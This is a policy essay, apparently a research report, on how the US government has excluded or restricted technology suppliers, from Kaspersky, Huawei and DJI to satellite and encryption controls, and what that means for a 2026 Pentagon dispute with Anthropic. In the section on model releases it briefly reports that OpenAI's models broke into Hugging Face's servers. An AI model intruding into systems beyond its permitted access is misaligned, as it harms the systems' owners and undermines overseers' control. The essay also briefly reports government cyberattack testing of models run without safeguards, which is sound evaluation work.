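Kaspersky then challenged the statute as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) found that the burden on the company was not so far out of proportion to the statute's stated purpose as to show that Congress meant to punish it. Congress had heard substantial expert testimony, and it did not have to "wait patiently" for a threat to cause provable harm. He also emphasised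 that the government had stopped only its own use of the software, and that everyone else remained free to buy it.

Kaspersky suggested milder measures, such as a ban with an end date or ordinary debarment. Tatel answered that debarment would have left the software on federal computers and would not have completely stopped contractors from using it in government work.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or cybersecurity services to anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) relied on a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries, which Commerce had never used to ban a company's products. The bureau warned that Kaspersky could install malicious software or withhold important updates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued BIS final decision to prohibit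 Kaspersky from providing products or services*. Kaspersky could update existing customers' software only until September 29, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky Software in US* (2024) explains.

Kaspersky closed its American business. That September its antivirus program removed itself from many customers' computers and installed another company's in its place. Kaspersky said it had told customers about the change, but some were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. The transfer kept customers protected, but it also showed how much control Kaspersky still had over their computers.

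### Why the cases against Xiaomi and Luokung failed

On January 14, 2021, six days before Trump's first term ended, the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung as "Communist Chinese military companies". It relied on a 1998 statute that covered companies owned by, controlled by, or affiliated with China's armed forces. A separate executive order barred Americans from investing in listed companies.

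The Pentagon's main stated reasons for listing Xiaomi were that the company planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for his contribution to "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing on March 12, three days before the investment ban would have applied to Xiaomi. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the same award, including the head of an infant formula company.

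The award and the investments might have mattered more under a different statute, but Contreras read "affiliated" to mean effective control or common ownership, and neither fact came close to showing that the military controlled Xiaomi. The Pentagon had also misquoted the legal standard in its memorandum. Contreras doubted that the matter was urgent, because the Pentagon had not used the statute for about 20 years and then listed dozens of companies within months.

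Contreras blocked Luokung's listing on May 5 for similar reasons. The Pentagon had cited the company's business with state bodies and technology that might have military uses, but a supplier can sell maps to a government without being under its control. The Pentagon agreed that month to remove Xiaomi from the list.

### DJI, Hesai and the successor list

Congress had already created a replacement list under Section 1260H of the defence act for fiscal 2021. The section defines Chinese military companies to include, among others, those that knowingly receive help from China's military planning system and contribute to the country's defence industry. The Pentagon therefore no longer has to prove control. A state honour like the one that was weak evidence against Xiaomi can be strong evidence under the new definition if the honour brings subsidies.

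The Pentagon first listed DJI, the world's largest drone maker, in October 2022. One reason it later gave was that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636 such centres. According to a news article, this status brought tax breaks and cash subsidies. DJI argued that the article did not prove it had received any, but the D.C. Circuit held on August 14, 2026 that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

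DJI won on a different point. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defence industry, and the trial judge had relied on other evidence instead. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) ruled that a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. He sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the unredacted explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

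DJI also complained that the Pentagon had listed it without notice, and lost. Four days later Hesai, the laser sensor maker, won on the same complaint. The two companies had made different arguments under the stigma-plus doctrine, which lets a company point either to a legal exclusion from government contracts or to being broadly shut out of its trade. DJI argued only that it had been shut out of its trade. It had lost two large customers and some state agencies' business, but it still held about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai relied on the legal exclusion, which also applied to DJI, so another listed company should make that argument even if its sales are strong.

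In Hesai's case, the Pentagon said that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to China. Judge Garcia replied in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was under suspicion. But the listing stayed in place, and the Pentagon had already relisted both companies in June 2026.

Even under the broader definition, a court can block a listing that rests on weak evidence. On August 7 a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* that the Pentagon removed the company in November but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds.

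DJI and Hesai do not appear to have left the list by late November. DJI also faces a separate FCC ban on new models. On November 17 the Pentagon opposed requests by DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, that the FCC reconsider its ban, according to *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026).

### How an exclusion spreads

Exclusions usually begin with the government's own systems, then reach its contractors, and sometimes end by closing the whole American market.

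| Supplier | Government purchases and systems | Contractors | The market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE | August 13, 2019 | August 13, 2020 | November 2022: no approval for new models |
| Kaspersky | September 2017: removal order; October 1, 2018: statutory ban | October 2018, for federal work | June 20, 2024: sales ban announced; September 29, 2024: updates end |
| DJI | December 2019: Pentagon may not buy Chinese drones | December 2025, for work with federal money | December 2025: no approval for new models |
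| Hesai and others on the Section 1260H list | June 30, 2026: no direct Pentagon contracts | June 30, 2027: no listed companies' products through other suppliers | None so far |
| Xiaomi and Luokung | None | None | Courts blocked the 2021 investment ban |

Restrictions spread partly because each one leaves an obvious gap. A ban on government purchases does not protect military plans on a contractor's network, and extending the ban to contractors still leaves out rural phone companies. Later officials can also build on earlier decisions. The Section 1260H list began as a report to Congress, and Congress then attached penalties to it. In July, Holland & Knight (2026) advised contractors to review their exposure to listed suppliers before the 2027 step.

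A restriction can spread because officials do nothing. A December 2024 law required the FCC to add DJI to its Covered List if no security agency finished reviewing the company's products within a year. DJI asked for the review, but no agency is known to have completed one. In December 2025, just before the deadline, the FCC listed nearly all new foreign-made drones, including DJI's.

Private buyers often drop a supplier before the law requires them to. A public warning was enough for the electronics chain Best Buy to stop selling Kaspersky's software days before the 2017 removal order, which did not apply to shops. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compares a Section 1260H listing to a "scarlet letter", a sign to others to keep away.

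These famous cases probably make escalation look more certain than it is, because exclusions that stay inside one agency, such as the narrow order against Acronis, attract little attention.

### What carries over to an American AI company

The concern about updates applies to any product that changes after the customer buys it. It is strongest for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace it overnight, much as Kaspersky replaced its program. It is weaker for Claude Gov, because the Pentagon tests new versions first. The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months, while rural carriers have spent years replacing Huawei's equipment. An agency that mistakenly keeps an AI supplier can therefore correct the mistake more quickly.

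Secrecy could be as much of a problem for an American company as it was for DJI. If an agency relies on classified intelligence, the supplier may not know what it has to rebut. The *DJI* ruling offers some protection, because the government's lawyers cannot supply in court an explanation that the agency failed to give. A developer facing a secret finding should ask the judge to read it and to let lawyers with security clearances see it.

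Contractors have the same reason to drop an American supplier early. Keeping the supplier means paying for legal advice and separate systems, while most of the loss from dropping it falls on the supplier. Lockheed Martin's quick move away from Claude resembles Best Buy's decision to drop Kaspersky, although Lockheed, unlike Best Buy, had Pentagon contracts to protect.

Huawei and Kaspersky could have been honest and still have had to obey Beijing or Moscow. No rival state has that power over Anthropic, so the Pentagon had to base its case on what the company might choose to do. Those choices are harder to infer from a country's laws, and the company's record matters more. A foreign agent could still steal or tamper with an American model, but that is a reason to demand better security from every developer.

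The government also has more ways to control an American company. It can inspect the company's offices, question its staff under oath and prosecute executives who sabotage a military system. It could do little of this to a company run from Moscow. Tatel could therefore reject Kaspersky's milder alternatives fairly easily, but the same reasoning is less convincing for a supplier in San Francisco.

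The gap in constitutional protection between foreign and US suppliers is narrower than it first appears. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Shenzhen could hardly claim, as Anthropic did, that the Pentagon was retaliating for its speech. But *Hesai* shows that a Chinese company can win on fair procedure, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both of Anthropic's claims in September.

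Congress also enacted the strongest of these exclusions, naming Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky in statutes, and the courts gave its judgment considerable weight. Congress has not named Anthropic. If it did, a court would apply Tatel's test, and the government would need to show a security purpose without the evidence about a hostile state that made its case against Kaspersky easy.

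## How security rules have bound American satellite, encryption and telephone companies

The US government excluded Huawei and Kaspersky because a foreign state might control them. It has also restricted American companies that no rival state controlled, mostly because it feared what customers might do with their products. These companies resemble American AI developers more closely than Huawei and Kaspersky do.

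### Communications satellites on the munitions list

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and related technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses exports of most products with both civilian and military uses, and in 1996 it took over licensing for commercial communications satellites. Commerce worked from published rules and had 90 days to act on an application, while State had no deadline and fewer staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*.

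In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation without a licence, and the Pentagon concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause of the crash. This alarmed Congress because satellite launchers and long-range missiles use much of the same technology. In 1998 Congress ordered all satellites and their parts back onto the State Department's munitions list, effective March 15, 1999. Satellites became the only items on the list whose controls the president could not adjust, as the White House later complained.

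Congress offered the manufacturers nothing in return. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found that the State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006. Companies still reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those years, mainly because of slow processing. In 2003 the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mostly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery, according to The Space Review. European firms began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts.

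Some American firms gave up sales that the rules may not have covered. One large company told the Bureau of Industry and Security, for its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), that it had refused to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products because it could not be sure the magnets were exempt.

Estimates of the lost market share vary widely. The first three in this table come from the Air Force study. The fourth is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as cited by Breaking Defense.

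| What it measures | US share before | US share after | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | Includes government satellites, so it also reflects public budgets |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Large American-built constellations, such as Iridium, inflated the first figure |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Counts satellites, not their value |
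| "Space commerce" | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) | The category is too vague to compare with the others |

The geostationary figure is the fairest measure of competitiveness because it leaves out the constellations, and it shows the smallest fall. Even that fall had other causes, since European governments were supporting their own manufacturers and some buyers preferred local products. American companies also still led the market in 1994 and 1995, when the State Department controlled these satellites.

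The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). A rough calculation gives about the same figure if the rules caused the entire fall in revenue share. American manufacturers averaged $4.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. At their old share of 63% they would have earned about $6.3 billion, which is $2.1 billion more a year, or $21 billion over ten years. But the losses that companies blamed on the rules came to about $590 million a year, little more than a quarter of that gap. Companies had a reason to overstate their losses, since they wanted the rules relaxed, but their reports also leave out customers who never asked an American firm for a price.

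The industry lobbied for years, but the strongest argument for reform came from the security agencies. The Departments of Defense and State reported to Congress in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that foreign suppliers sold equivalent satellites and that controlling ordinary ones as weapons brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Congress restored the president's authority in January 2013, and most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014. Military and high-performance satellites stayed on the munitions list, and Congress kept the ban on exports to China, the country that had prompted the original law.

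### Paying a company to withhold its pictures

An American company needs a federal licence to operate an imaging satellite. In 1994 President Clinton opened the market for high-resolution pictures, but his directive let the Commerce Secretary limit what a licensed company collects or distributes when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control. Rowberg (2002), in *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, noted that the government had never used this power and would probably face a lawsuit if it did. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, a broadcasters' association had promised to challenge the first use as a prior restraint, a ban on publication that courts almost never allow.

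When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency avoided that fight by buying exclusive rights to pictures of the region from Space Imaging, whose Ikonos satellite could distinguish objects about a metre across. The company promised that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else, as SIGNAL reported. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* put the price at $1,912,500 a month, and the agency paid another $20 for each square kilometre of imagery it ordered. The agency renewed the deal in November and kept the pictures from the public until at least January 5, 2002, according to UPI (2001).

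Space Imaging had good reason to accept because it was struggling. Its industry had yet to make a profit and depended largely on federal purchases. In 2003 the agency gave the company a longer contract, worth at least $120 million over three years and up to $500 million over five, as SpaceNews reported.

The purchase worked because the press had no other source of equally detailed pictures. Foreign commercial satellites took less detailed ones, and a sharper American satellite was not due to supply images until February, according to Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media*. France also forbade its company Spot Image to sell pictures of Afghanistan, FlightGlobal reported. Rowberg predicted that both exclusive purchases and shutter control would work less well as other countries launched better satellites.

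Since 2020, Commerce has taken foreign competition into account by sorting imaging satellites into three tiers. If a satellite's pictures are no better than those available from foreign companies, its operator does not have to obey shutter-control orders. The strictest conditions apply to satellites with no equal anywhere.

In 2026 the government obtained similar restrictions by asking for them. After the war with Iran began, the American companies Planet Labs and Vantor limited access to images of the Middle East. Both had federal contracts, and both insisted that no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet first delayed new images by four days, then by 14. In April it agreed to a US government request to withhold them indefinitely and called this voluntary, according to TheWrap's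 *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

Officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American forces. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security non-profit, argued in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the restriction seemed to affect public understanding of the war more than the battlefield. Planet's earlier pictures had shown how much a strike had damaged an Iranian school.

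SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. By November restrictions were in force, whether reimposed or never lifted, and also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Such a plan could make withholding imagery, until now voluntary, a condition of doing business with the government.

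### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled most of it as a munition. Companies could readily export mass-market programs only if the programs used keys of 40 bits or fewer, which allow at most about 1.1 trillion combinations. Netscape sold a browser with weaker encryption abroad than in the United States. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

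The Clinton administration wanted strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for devices such as telephones. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials planned to create a market for it by buying Clipper phones for the government, making the chip a federal standard and letting companies export it more easily than other strong encryption. AT&T agreed to put it in a security device for telephones, and the Justice Department reportedly ordered about 9,000 of them.

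The method had worked with the Data Encryption Standard, which the government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977 and banks adopted too. But the Clipper chip was worse for private buyers than the products they could already get. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and few companies bought one either. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could bypass the key-holding system in under an hour on average and still use the chip's strong encryption.

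In late 1996 the administration agreed to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products that let investigators recover the keys. Software companies and civil liberties groups fought this, and by 1999 more than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Better technology was also making 56-bit encryption easier to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The next year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, including at least 167 with strong encryption.

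Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, was suing for the right to publish it without an export licence. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. But the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government then changed its rules. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

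*Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as one. The Sixth Circuit did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but it left open whether the export rules were lawful.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a single technical review. It also let anyone publish open-source encryption code after notifying the government. The old limits still caused harm years later. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade encryption their software still supported, which left Americans as exposed as anyone else.

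### Qwest and the contracts that did not come

The government may have withheld a contract from Qwest, a Denver telephone company, but a withheld contract leaves much less evidence than a published rule. Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, met NSA officials on February 27, 2001 to discuss contracts. In court papers unsealed in 2007, he claimed that the agency had asked for help with a surveillance programme he thought illegal, and that it withheld work worth hundreds of millions of dollars after he refused.

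By then a jury had convicted Nacchio of insider trading for selling $52 million of Qwest shares in 2001, when he knew the company was likely to miss its targets. He had wanted to argue that he was optimistic about the company because he expected secret government contracts. The judge kept out much of the classified evidence, so the jury never heard that defence. An appeals panel ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full Tenth Circuit restored the conviction in 2009 by five to four.

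No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Nacchio clearly stood to benefit from the claim, and an agency can choose another supplier for many ordinary reasons. But secrecy prevented anyone outside the case from checking his account, so his conviction does not show that he invented it. His lawyer separately claimed in 2006 that Qwest had refused after September 11 to hand over customers' call records without a warrant. USA Today reported the same refusal from its own sources, so this claim has more support than the one about retaliation.

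Even on Nacchio's account, the lost contracts were small for a company with more than $16 billion in revenue in 2001. GSA still chose Qwest in 2007 as one of three suppliers for a large federal telecoms contract, although Nacchio had left five years earlier. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against companies accused of helping the NSA, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, which the Ninth Circuit upheld.

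### Why some restrictions lasted, and how AI compares

Foreign substitutes weakened the security case for both the satellite and the encryption rules, but slowly, because officials had to accept that the substitutes were good enough. In AI, Chinese developers already give away capable open models, so a long ban on serving foreign customers would lead many of them to switch to those. Among the most advanced models, however, the closest replacement for Anthropic's Mythos is probably another American model, which Commerce could also restrict. The American lead may not last, since a rival can copy or download software much faster than it can build a satellite factory. A control on models could use the same test as the 2020 imaging rules and loosen once foreign companies sell an equivalent.

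A large private market makes it harder for the government to set terms as a buyer. Space Imaging needed the mapping agency's business, and the US government is one of Planet's largest customers. Encryption companies sold mostly to businesses and the public, so government purchases could not make the Clipper chip a success. Anthropic, which gets less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, is much more like the encryption companies.

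Buying exclusive use of a model would also cost far more than buying Ikonos pictures. The buyer would have to compensate the developer for lost sales, which for Anthropic may have reached about $230 million during the June interruption alone. The Pentagon could more easily pay for exclusive use of a specialised model before the developer has other customers for it.

Organised opposition helped to change both export rules, but satellite makers had to lobby for more than a decade. They had a common interest because the same law hurt them all. AI developers are more divided. Trade associations and some of OpenAI's employees supported Anthropic in court, but OpenAI signed a Pentagon agreement within days of Anthropic's exclusion. Each developer can gain customers when officials restrict a rival. A rule that covered every frontier model would probably unite them more than an order against one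 company. The satellite makers also needed allies inside the security agencies. AI developers may find such allies in offices that use their models, such as those at NASA and the NSA that adopted Mythos.

A clear licensing process can make a restriction last longer because companies can plan for it. The Commerce Department still reviews some encryption exports more than 26 years after the rules were relaxed in 2000. For many of those products, a company may ship to private customers 30 days after it applies unless officials object or ask for more information. AI developers have less information to plan with, since the June 2026 review framework is still unpublished and the June 12 export order came without a published standard. If officials publish a technical threshold, they will need to update it regularly, as the history of the 40-bit limit shows.

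How quickly a rule can be lifted also depends on who wrote it. The Commerce Secretary alone lifted the June order in less than three weeks. In the satellite case, the president had to wait for Congress, even though his own departments opposed the rule. If Congress puts a list of restricted models into a statute, the list could easily stay in force long after those models become ordinary. Congress could avoid this by setting an expiry date or letting officials remove models that no longer pose a special risk.

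Courts influenced some of these restrictions without issuing a final ruling. The threat of a lawsuit helped persuade the Pentagon to buy the Afghan pictures instead of invoking shutter control. In *Bernstein* and in the lawsuit an Anthropic customer filed in June, the government relaxed the challenged rule before a court could settle whether it was lawful. That helped the companies affected but left the underlying power largely intact.

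*Bernstein*'s reasoning would help a developer most if Commerce stopped it from publishing code. Model weights are a harder case because people can't read them the way they read source code, and the Ninth Circuit panel limited its ruling to source code. A company that only sells access to a model has an even weaker claim, since it isn't trying to publish the model.

A developer in Qwest's position would have even less basis for a lawsuit. Hegseth and Trump attacked Anthropic in public, and Judge Lin used their words as evidence of retaliation. But if an agency stops awarding contracts to a company without giving a reason, the company has no order to challenge and may never learn why it lost the work.

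## Judging whether the pressure achieves its aims

Public pressure on AI developers leaves more evidence than an agency quietly ceasing to award contracts, as the NSA may have done with Qwest. Its results are still hard to judge, partly because officials have several aims. They want assured military access to good models, secure government systems and safer models. Critics suspect they also want to make developers conform politically and deter other firms from resisting.

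The same measure can serve some of these aims and undermine others. Excluding Anthropic removed a supplier the Pentagon distrusted, but it also removed a model that US forces were using in a war. If another developer removes its technical controls to avoid being excluded too, the military gets easier access to a model that may be less safe.

To credit a measure with a result, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it.

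| Aim | Change to look for | Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured military access | A tested replacement for each important task | The Pentagon's plans for other suppliers before February 2026 | Rival models were improving anyway |
| Secure government systems | Fewer hidden faults and interruptions | The same tests on Claude and its replacements | Better testing of every model |
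| Safer models | Faults found and fixed before release | Similar models that nobody reviewed | Developers' own fear of accidents |
| Political conformity | Different answers to paired political questions | Answers from before July 2025, and from models not sold to agencies | Retraining for other reasons |
| Deterrence | Firms drop restrictions or criticise officials less | Firms with and without federal business | Firms want the work Anthropic lost |

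The public evidence is mostly company statements, court declarations and the dates of a few decisions, with little from comparisons like these.

### Whether Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on February 27, supports all lawful national security uses of Claude apart from the company's two exceptions. On November 20, Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because of its terms of service, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said those terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", a much broader restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic had asked for. He may have meant the company's standard terms for commercial customers. After nearly nine months of excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon still had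 not obtained the terms it wanted.

The Commerce Department's export order in June changed Anthropic's behavior. Within 18 days the company had a new filter and had promised officials more early access to its models. Anthropic might have fixed the bypass anyway, but probably more slowly if its two newest models had still been on the market.

The two demands differed in several ways. Commerce objected to a specific fault, and the company lost sales every day until officials were satisfied. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up a principle, and a court blocked the broadest part of the ban within a month. With only one case of each, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

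### What the Pentagon gained from rival suppliers

Several rivals agreed to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, and OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses principle with limits around it. The dates make these agreements less convincing as evidence that Anthropic's treatment deterred other companies from resisting. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, published before the February deadline, cites a senior Pentagon official who said that xAI had already agreed to classified use of Grok and that other companies were close to agreeing. Google had dropped its pledge against AI weapons a year earlier. These companies may have been responding to Hegseth's January strategy or to the market, but not to a designation he hadn't yet announced.

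Anthropic's exclusion also gave its rivals a chance to win business. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, an article on a technology news site, describes executives pushing to replace Claude while employees lobbied publicly against the designation. A signed contract doesn't show whether a company signed because it feared exclusion or because it wanted the work. An analyst could learn more by comparing each company's draft terms from before February 27 with the contract it signed, but most of these contracts are unpublished. Bidding records would also help, because announcements leave out companies that read the Pentagon's terms and decided not to bid.

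Anthropic's later success probably weakened any deterrent effect. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the company raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale, a record for a listing, while it was still shut out of Pentagon work. A smaller company could not count on the same support from investors.

On access, the Pentagon now has several suppliers for its classified networks instead of one, but it was already pursuing the others in February. The number of suppliers is also a poor measure of what commanders can do. It would be better to give Claude and its replacements the same intelligence and planning tasks and compare the results. Without that comparison, nobody outside the department can answer the former Pentagon official Horowitz, who asked how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's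 talent and technology.

The security gain is even harder to measure. The government conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than other models that nobody can fully inspect. Replacing it therefore improves security only if the new suppliers are more trustworthy than Anthropic, which software tests cannot measure directly.

### Whether developers release models differently

Since June, developers have confirmed giving the government early access to at least four models. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest effect of official pressure, because the company said it acted at the government's request and disliked doing so. Without the request, it would probably have released the model more widely on June 26, about two weeks before it did.

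The effect of White House pressure is less clear in the other cases. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners in April, before the executive order, and Google presented its restrictions on Gemini 4 Argon as its own precaution. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, which gave every developer a reason for caution unrelated to the White House.

Earlier access also does not prove that the models became safer. To prove that, officials would have to show that reviewers found a fault and the developer fixed it before release. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is the closest example, but it predates the June order, and the results of the newer reviews are secret. The government could publish the number of serious faults found and fixed without describing any of them.

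In the prospectus it filed with securities regulators on October 26, Anthropic warned that political pressure could affect which models it releases, where it operates and which customers it serves, according to TuttoTech's Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). A prospectus lists what might happen, so this does not show that Anthropic has withheld a model for political reasons.

There is even less evidence on political conformity. The neutrality order and the GSA clause record what officials asked for, but not whether any model's answers changed. Researchers could test this by asking archived models from before July 2025 and current models the same pairs of political questions. The order would be the likely cause if only the versions sold to agencies had changed, but if every version had changed, the developer might have been responding to its users.

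### Whether anyone speaks less freely

Anthropic has continued to speak out. In its prospectus, it warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety, but says it expects to continue its advocacy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes the company's political spending in the midterm elections as one of several "power moves".

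But Anthropic is the wrong company for this test, because it had already chosen to fight in public. The pressure would matter most to companies and researchers who had not yet spoken. The evidence about them comes mainly from the court cases, where trade associations and AI researchers who supported Anthropic predicted that others would keep silent. These supporters had not kept silent themselves, and employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a brief for Anthropic. People too frightened to sign don't appear in this record, so counting signatures can't show how many stayed quiet.

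Companies may also have noticed that opponents can use their warnings against them. Foretek (2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in November by citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A cautious lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise it to publish fewer such warnings, but this is a guess about what companies will do.

A survey would be better evidence. For a doctoral thesis completed in February 2023, Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them to explain the answers. He asked whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and whether they worried that defence work would damage their image. Because his survey predates the 2026 dispute, it provides a baseline. Researchers could repeat these questions and add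 one on whether respondents had held back criticism of the government. If firms with federal contracts held back much more than similar firms without them, that would suggest the pressure had an effect.

Research on other kinds of procurement rules shows that such effects can be measured. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller estimated the effect of federal affirmative action rules for contractors by using differences in when workplaces came under the rules and when they left them. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing even after the rules stopped applying, which Miller argues was partly because employers had improved how they screened applicants.

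GSA's AI clause allows a similar comparison because it began applying to new contracts in October 2026 and will apply to existing ones later. Researchers could check whether vendors covered early also began offering private customers the same data protections, and whether they kept offering them after their federal contracts ended.

### How allies are preparing to lose access

The June export order also affected organizations it was not meant to influence. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and usually had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

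Britain shows what a well-resourced ally can do about this. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI firms. A group of British companies is also building an open national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws some 25 to 35 times as much. The British government decided on the spending before June 12, so the order did not cause it, but the order did give ministers another argument for the spending.

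Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open model on their own computers as a fallback. The fallback would be noticeably weaker for cyber defence. In July the British and American testing institutes ran Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, through a simulated 32-step cyberattack. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, run without safeguards, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models completed it six or seven times.

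Allies may turn to alternatives to American models, as Europe did with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, although the United States was an ally and offered GPS free, partly because Washington could deny the service in a crisis. Allies that build or buy substitutes for American models will also be harder for Washington to influence later.

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate four assurances: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies when access ends. The United States would give up little by publishing criteria. Exemptions are practical, since Lutnick granted some to trusted partners two weeks after his first letter. Advance consultation is harder, because a government that fears an imminent attack will not want to wait for its allies. It could agree to consult them within a few days in an emergency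 and beforehand in all other cases. Financial compensation seems unlikely, but a hospital or power company would benefit more from guaranteed time to move critical systems to another model.

These proposals come from an unreviewed draft, which acknowledges that it generalises from one episode. It answers the objection that June was an aberration by pointing out that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

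### Who should hold these powers

Pentagon officials argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Michael feared that forces would get used to a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency. CBS News reported that officials gave Anthropic the example of responding to an intercontinental missile. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, reads the September ruling as confirming that the military need not rely on such a supplier. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told CBS News that Claude still invents facts and could cause an unintended escalation if it made final targeting decisions without a person involved. A missile attack leaves little time to correct such a mistake, so the officials' example also supports Anthropic's concern.

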